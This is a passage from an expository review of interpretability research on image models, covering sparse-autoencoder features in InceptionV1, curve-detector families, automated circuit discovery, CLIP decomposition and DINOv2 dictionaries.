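She ran ImageNet's training photographs through the network, recorded the layer's activity at ten positions in each, and trained on 5 billion such records. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so she favoured those with strong activity. Her dictionaries had twice as many features as neurons for conv2d0, four times as many for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b. To save computing time, she used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.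 The 5×5 branch has 96 neurons, so its dictionary had 768 features.

Gorton also corrected her copy of InceptionV1. The original ran in Google's TensorFlow, and she used a copy that the Lucent library had converted to another framework, PyTorch. The copy's normalization layers, which reduce a neuron's activation when other neurons at the same position are active, differed slightly from the original's, and this changed the network's behaviour significantly. Gorton submitted her fix to the library, but earlier results from the uncorrected copy may describe a somewhat different network.

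### What single neurons had hidden

Some of the new features were easy to interpret even though no single neuron showed them clearly. One feature in conv2d1 responds to a gradual change in brightness. The OpenAI survey could not categorize neuron 44, which contributes most to this feature. The dictionary divides the neuron's activity among brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side. The dictionary splits it into a general boundary detector and a detector for the edge of fur.

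To judge a feature, Gorton looked at photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of activation, from zero to the maximum. This guards against naming a feature from its strongest examples alone, though she was the only judge.

For curves she had a better test, because she could reuse the OpenAI team's computer-drawn arcs. Some of her features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that fell in the gaps between those neurons. The team had thought its "double-curve" neurons helped fill these gaps.

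Gorton examined one of the double-curve neurons, neuron 359 of mixed3b. It contributes mainly to three features, two that each respond to a different curve and a third that still responds to both. She suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on using features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger.

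This fits her suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the penalty would favour the split whatever the later layers do with neuron 359. Suppose that a left-facing curve excites neuron 359 with strength 1 and a group of other neurons, which respond only to left-facing curves, also with strength 1. One feature for the whole pattern has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. A double-curve feature plus a second feature for the rest have a total strength of 2, so the penalty is lower for single-curve features. One would have to read the weights from mixed3b into mixed4a to see whether later neurons use neuron 359 together with the left-facing group or separately.

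Gorton calls the study a very early report. She gives no figure for how much of each layer's activity the dictionaries reproduce, and she didn't put the reproduced activity back into the network to see whether the network still classified photographs correctly. She also didn't trace circuits between the features. So the study is good evidence that early vision contains features the neuron survey missed, but it doesn't show how many there are or how they connect.

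A later version of the paper also corrects Gorton's assumption that each feature stays within one branch of a layer. When she trained a dictionary on all of mixed3b, some features had about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, others had almost none there, and many seemed to spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so her results for curves should hold up well, but her single-branch dictionaries must have missed other features.

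### One feature or many

The OpenAI team had sorted neurons into families by hand. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried to automate the sorting. She ran each photograph through the network in 16 rotations, along with mirror images of all 16, and recorded the activity of layer mixed3b at the same point of the picture in all 32 versions. The autoencoder received the activity for the original picture only, but had to predict the activity for every version. Each learned feature therefore includes a record of how it changes when the picture is rotated or mirrored.

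Turning a feature just means moving the parts of this record around, so a program can check whether two features are rotated or mirrored copies. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the records of two features and $g$ is any of the 32 transformations, their similarity is

$$S_{ij}=\max_g\,\cos\big(d_i,\;g\,d_j\big)$$

When Gorton plotted the features by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the team's families. Features from an ordinary autoencoder formed much less distinct clusters. Some of that difference comes from the method, since the measure treats rotated copies as the same feature and the comparison plot didn't. The records themselves are more informative because they show that a curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matches itself after half a turn, as a line should.

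If a program can group all the curve features so easily, perhaps they are really one feature. Gorton had posted evidence for this in 2024, and in 2026 Fel and colleagues built a dictionary around the idea. Its units are blocks, each a small group of directions. Training limits how many blocks can be active at once, but an active block can combine its directions freely:

$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

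Here $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates. The norm of $z_g$ gives the strength of the feature, and the coordinates specify which version of the feature is present, such as which way a curve faces.

They first tried this on artificial data made by adding up points from known circles, spheres and similar shapes. The block dictionaries recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. But the data had exactly the structure the method assumes, so the result shows only that block dictionaries work well if networks have that structure.

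In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues gave it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and split its response to a curve at angle $\theta$ into waves:

$$m(\theta)\approx\sum_{\omega}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The wave with $\omega=1$ repeats once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The wave with $\omega=2$ accounts for 18% and has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. The wave with $\omega=3$ accounts for 12%.

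A made-up neuron shows what the faster waves are good for. If it weights all three equally and they peak at the same angle, its value before the ReLU is proportional to

$$0.77\cos\theta+0.42\cos2\theta+0.35\cos3\theta$$

where each number is the square root of that wave's share. The sum is positive only within about 54 degrees of the preferred orientation. With the first wave alone, the neuron would fire up to 90 degrees away. The faster waves make the detector more selective, much like the bell-shaped tuning curves that the OpenAI team had measured.

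Fel and colleagues also use the second wave to explain why some curve neurons respond again when a curve is rotated half a turn. If neuron 359's two curves face nearly opposite ways, it may likewise be responding to the second wave of a single feature rather than to a mixture of features.

The plots of 2020 already imply that the activations of the ten neurons trace a closed loop, which makes the claim that they "read from" a single surface less surprising. As a drawn curve turns, one neuron's response falls while the next one's rises, and after a full turn all ten are back where they started. The new findings are that one learned block captures the whole loop and how the response divides into waves. Together they give a shorter description of the family. These measurements of activity can't show whether later layers treat the loop as one thing, which again depends on the weights.

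### Circuits found by a program

Weights had been the slow part of the original work, and other researchers had started to automate it before Gorton's study. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Hamblin and colleagues at Harvard describe a program that looks for the smallest part of a network that still makes a chosen neuron respond as before. It works with kernels, the grids of weights that connect one neuron to another. Its most successful version scores each kernel by

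$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\left|\,a(x,y)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a(x,y)}\right|$$

where $a(x,y)$ is what the kernel contributes at each position of an $H$ by $W$ grid, and $f$ is the response of the chosen neuron. The program then removes the kernels with the lowest scores.

They tested the pruning method on 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels. They measured success by correlating each neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after pruning. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than choosing those with the largest weights.

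This matters for the OpenAI team's work because the team usually started from the largest weights. The comparison covers whole circuits back to the pixels, so it is weaker evidence about a single step between neighbouring layers. Still, a large weight from a neuron that rarely fires may matter less than a small weight from one that fires constantly, and detecting this requires measuring the neurons' activity.

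The detailed examples all come from AlexNet. One of its neurons depends on 12,864 kernels, and the program found 13 that closely reproduce the neuron's responses, few enough to draw in one diagram. The diagram suggested that the neuron mostly detects a magenta dot, although its feature visualization looked far more complicated.

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether a polysemantic neuron might have a single hidden meaning. They chose an AlexNet neuron that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders, then extracted one circuit for each. If the neuron were responding to some property that terriers and cylinders share, a circuit that preserved one response should also preserve the other, but neither circuit did. The two circuits used the same first-layer filters but differed in later layers. When the researchers instead split the pictures at random into two mixed groups, the resulting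 circuits were nearly the same. For InceptionV1's neuron 55, Olah and colleagues could say only that they saw nothing in common between cats and cars. The same experiment would settle the question for that neuron, and people would need to look at the pictures only to sort them.

Even with a high correlation on 2,000 photographs, the method can miss a neuron's rare functions. If a second function matters in one photograph in 10,000, the sample will probably not include an example of it, and the program will discard the weights behind it. The method also produces one circuit per neuron, so a complete account would have to combine thousands of overlapping circuits.

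Later programs mostly start from a concept instead of a neuron. *EXP-CAM* (2025) credits Rajaram and colleagues with extending automatic circuit discovery to vision models and showing that editing the circuits could change a model's predictions. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), the Rajaram group's method takes a few example pictures and links neurons across layers by multiplying activations by gradients. The paper criticizes the method for producing a single circuit that merges everything the examples have in common.

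*Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska, 2026) describes a stricter test for vision transformers. It removes an object from a photograph, fills in the hole, and runs both pictures through the model. The connections in the proposed circuit then carry values from the original photograph, while all the others carry values from the altered one. If the model still recognizes the object, the circuit is enough to recognize it. Žukowska considers this the first method of its kind for vision transformers to select connections and not just components. Another weakness is that a small change in the example pictures can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the choice of neurons stays the same under limited changes to the examples. This makes a circuit reproducible, but someone still has to work out what its neurons detect.

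### Is InceptionV1 finished?

The later layers, which the systematic survey never reached, have had only exploratory studies. Gorton trained dictionaries on every layer of the network and posted preliminary results for mixed5b, the last one. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, she found interpretable features there and a circuit connecting them to the layer before. This is encouraging because mixed5b's feature visualizations had looked like nonsensical collages in 2017.

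*Uncovering Branch specialization* covers the five layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e. Its author, Matthew Bozoukov, trained each dictionary on about a billion activations, with 16 times as many features as neurons and exactly 32 features active at a time. He found features for animals facing left or right, for animals in one part of the picture, and, in later layers, for particular kinds of dog.

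One of Bozoukov's circuits looks much like the dog-head circuit of 2020. Features in mixed4b for left-facing and right-facing animals both feed a feature in mixed4c for animals' faces, which feeds features in mixed4d for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. His method for finding these links was rough. He removed the activity most closely related to a feature, found where the next layer changed most, and picked the feature that resembled the change. This can find one strong link but misses the other inputs, including any inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing pathways.

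His evidence that features specialize by branch also needs care. He counts the animal-face feature as specialized because about 40% of its "total norm" lies in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. If "norm" means the ordinary length of a vector, a feature spread perfectly evenly over the layer would already score

$$\sqrt{\frac{64}{512}}\approx 35\%$$

so 40% would be hardly any specialization. (If he added up squared weights, an even spread would give only 12.5%, and the result would be much stronger.) He also used the Lucent library, and doesn't mention whether his copy included Gorton's correction.

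Bozoukov gives examples of features but doesn't catalogue them all, and he says that much remains to be done. The five layers have 2,896 neurons, and his dictionaries contain 16 times as many features, or 46,336. At one minute each, a person could look at all of them in about 770 hours, or less than five months of full-time work. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, more than 700 times as many. Bozoukov suggests automated methods for labelling the features in his dictionaries, including an AI agent that runs its own experiments on a model.

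Labeling the features would complete only the first of Olah's two steps. Mixed4a and mixed4b alone have 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, possible connections between their features. Most are probably negligible, but someone would have to show that. A feature might also extend over several layers, in which case a separate dictionary for each layer would split it up. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with whether sparsity is the right goal. A new description of the curve detectors, the part of InceptionV1 that researchers know best, appeared as recently as 2026.

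### CLIP in labelled parts

Most of the recent work on image models concerns transformers, including the versions of CLIP that use one to process images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each as a token. Its layers add their results to the residual stream, so the final embedding of an image is itself a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$a=P\Big(r_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{l,h,i}+\sum_l m_l\Big)$$

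where $r_0$ is the starting value, $c_{l,h,i}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ brings in from patch $i$, $m_l$ is the output of the ordinary neurons in layer $l$, and $P$ is the last matrix of weights.

CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, so each term of this sum can be compared with texts directly. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt use this to label the parts of the model with words in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). If the texts that best match one head's output all name colours, for example, "colour" is a reasonable label for the head. The Distill team had needed optimized pictures and hand-sorted photographs to label the parts of a model.

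The sum accounts for the entire embedding, which no dictionary does. But each term shows only what a head added from a patch, not why the head attended to that patch or how earlier layers had produced the patch's contents. A neuron in an early layer may add almost nothing to the sum directly and still matter a great deal, because later heads use its output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore traces a neuron's effect one step further, through later attention heads. It does not cover longer paths, whose number multiplies with every layer.

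Sparse autoencoders came late to vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) still described them as understudied there. A good sparse autoencoder for a vision model can need many more features active at a time than one for a language model. In some cases, replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction made the model perform slightly better. A reconstruction that outperforms the original isn't an accurate description of it, because it leaves out some of the mistakes that anyone trying to understand the model needs to see.

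A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features have the right names. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, test a name by changing the feature and observing the effect on the model's output. This is the same kind of evidence as the team's dog-head experiment, and a program can repeat the test for any number of features. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an automated judge looked at generated pictures for 100 random features and 100 random neurons. It counted 74% of the features as successes and found them clearly easier to interpret than the neurons. The paper calls this a small pilot, and the result is also limited because such pictures show little beyond what activates a feature most strongly.

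### 32,000 features for DINOv2

The largest catalogue so far is for DINOv2, the model trained without labels. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Using only eight features per image patch, the dictionary reproduces more than 88% of the variation in the model's final activity.

Fel's later study of curves offers a rough way to judge whether the DINOv2 dictionary's 88% is enough. The researchers rounded the activity of a newer model, DINOv3, more and more coarsely and measured how well it still worked. Classifying images and outlining objects hardly suffered until the rounded version captured only about 80% of the variation. Estimating depth needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. By that standard, the DINOv2 dictionary would be good enough for the first two tasks and slightly short for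 the third. The comparison favors the dictionary, because a dictionary may omit a rare feature completely, while rounding only blurs everything a little.

Simple classifiers on top of DINOv2 are linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each dictionary feature contributes to their answers. If a classifier gives a category the weights $w$, and feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the feature adds $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ to that category's score. Fel, Wang and colleagues averaged these contributions and found that many features important for classification fire everywhere in the picture except on the object. The dictionary also contained features for object borders, which help with outlining, and three groups of cues for depth.

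People find DINOv2's features harder to understand than they think, as the clicking test by Colin and colleagues showed with a different dictionary.

A more basic problem is that an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained twice on the same model, can learn different features each time. Everyone studying InceptionV1 has the same neurons to label, but two research groups with different dictionaries can't divide the work of labelling, and neither can claim to have the definitive list of the model's features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reduces the problem by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of activity that real images produce. This makes the results much more consistent between runs, though they could still be wrong in the same way each time.

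*Into the Rabbit Hull* questions whether separate directions are the right units. The learned directions overlap more than the theory of nearly perpendicular features predicts, and they cluster by task. The paper proposes instead that the model represents each patch as a mixture of a few landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours.

The blocks that Fel and colleagues used for curves are one way to respond to this doubt. In DINOv3, the blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. When the researchers rendered twelve objects with an artificial sun moving around them, one block's strength followed the brightness of the scene. Only the light changed, so this is good evidence that the block tracked lighting.

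They also argue for blocks because blocks shorten the description of a network's activity. Specifying which 8 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 89 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the 24 active directions individually, out of 24,576, would take about 271 bits. Both methods also require sending 24 coordinates. When the researchers compared the full description length, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3's activity. The shortest description may not match the one the network's weights use, but it would leave people with fewer things to name.

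All of these catalogues describe activity at one or a few points in a large model. A full explanation would be more realistic for a small classifier with a narrow task. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies one that only distinguishes types of aircraft. But its dictionary covers only the last stage of the network, where the features are closest to the output, and doesn't explain how earlier stages build those features from pixels.
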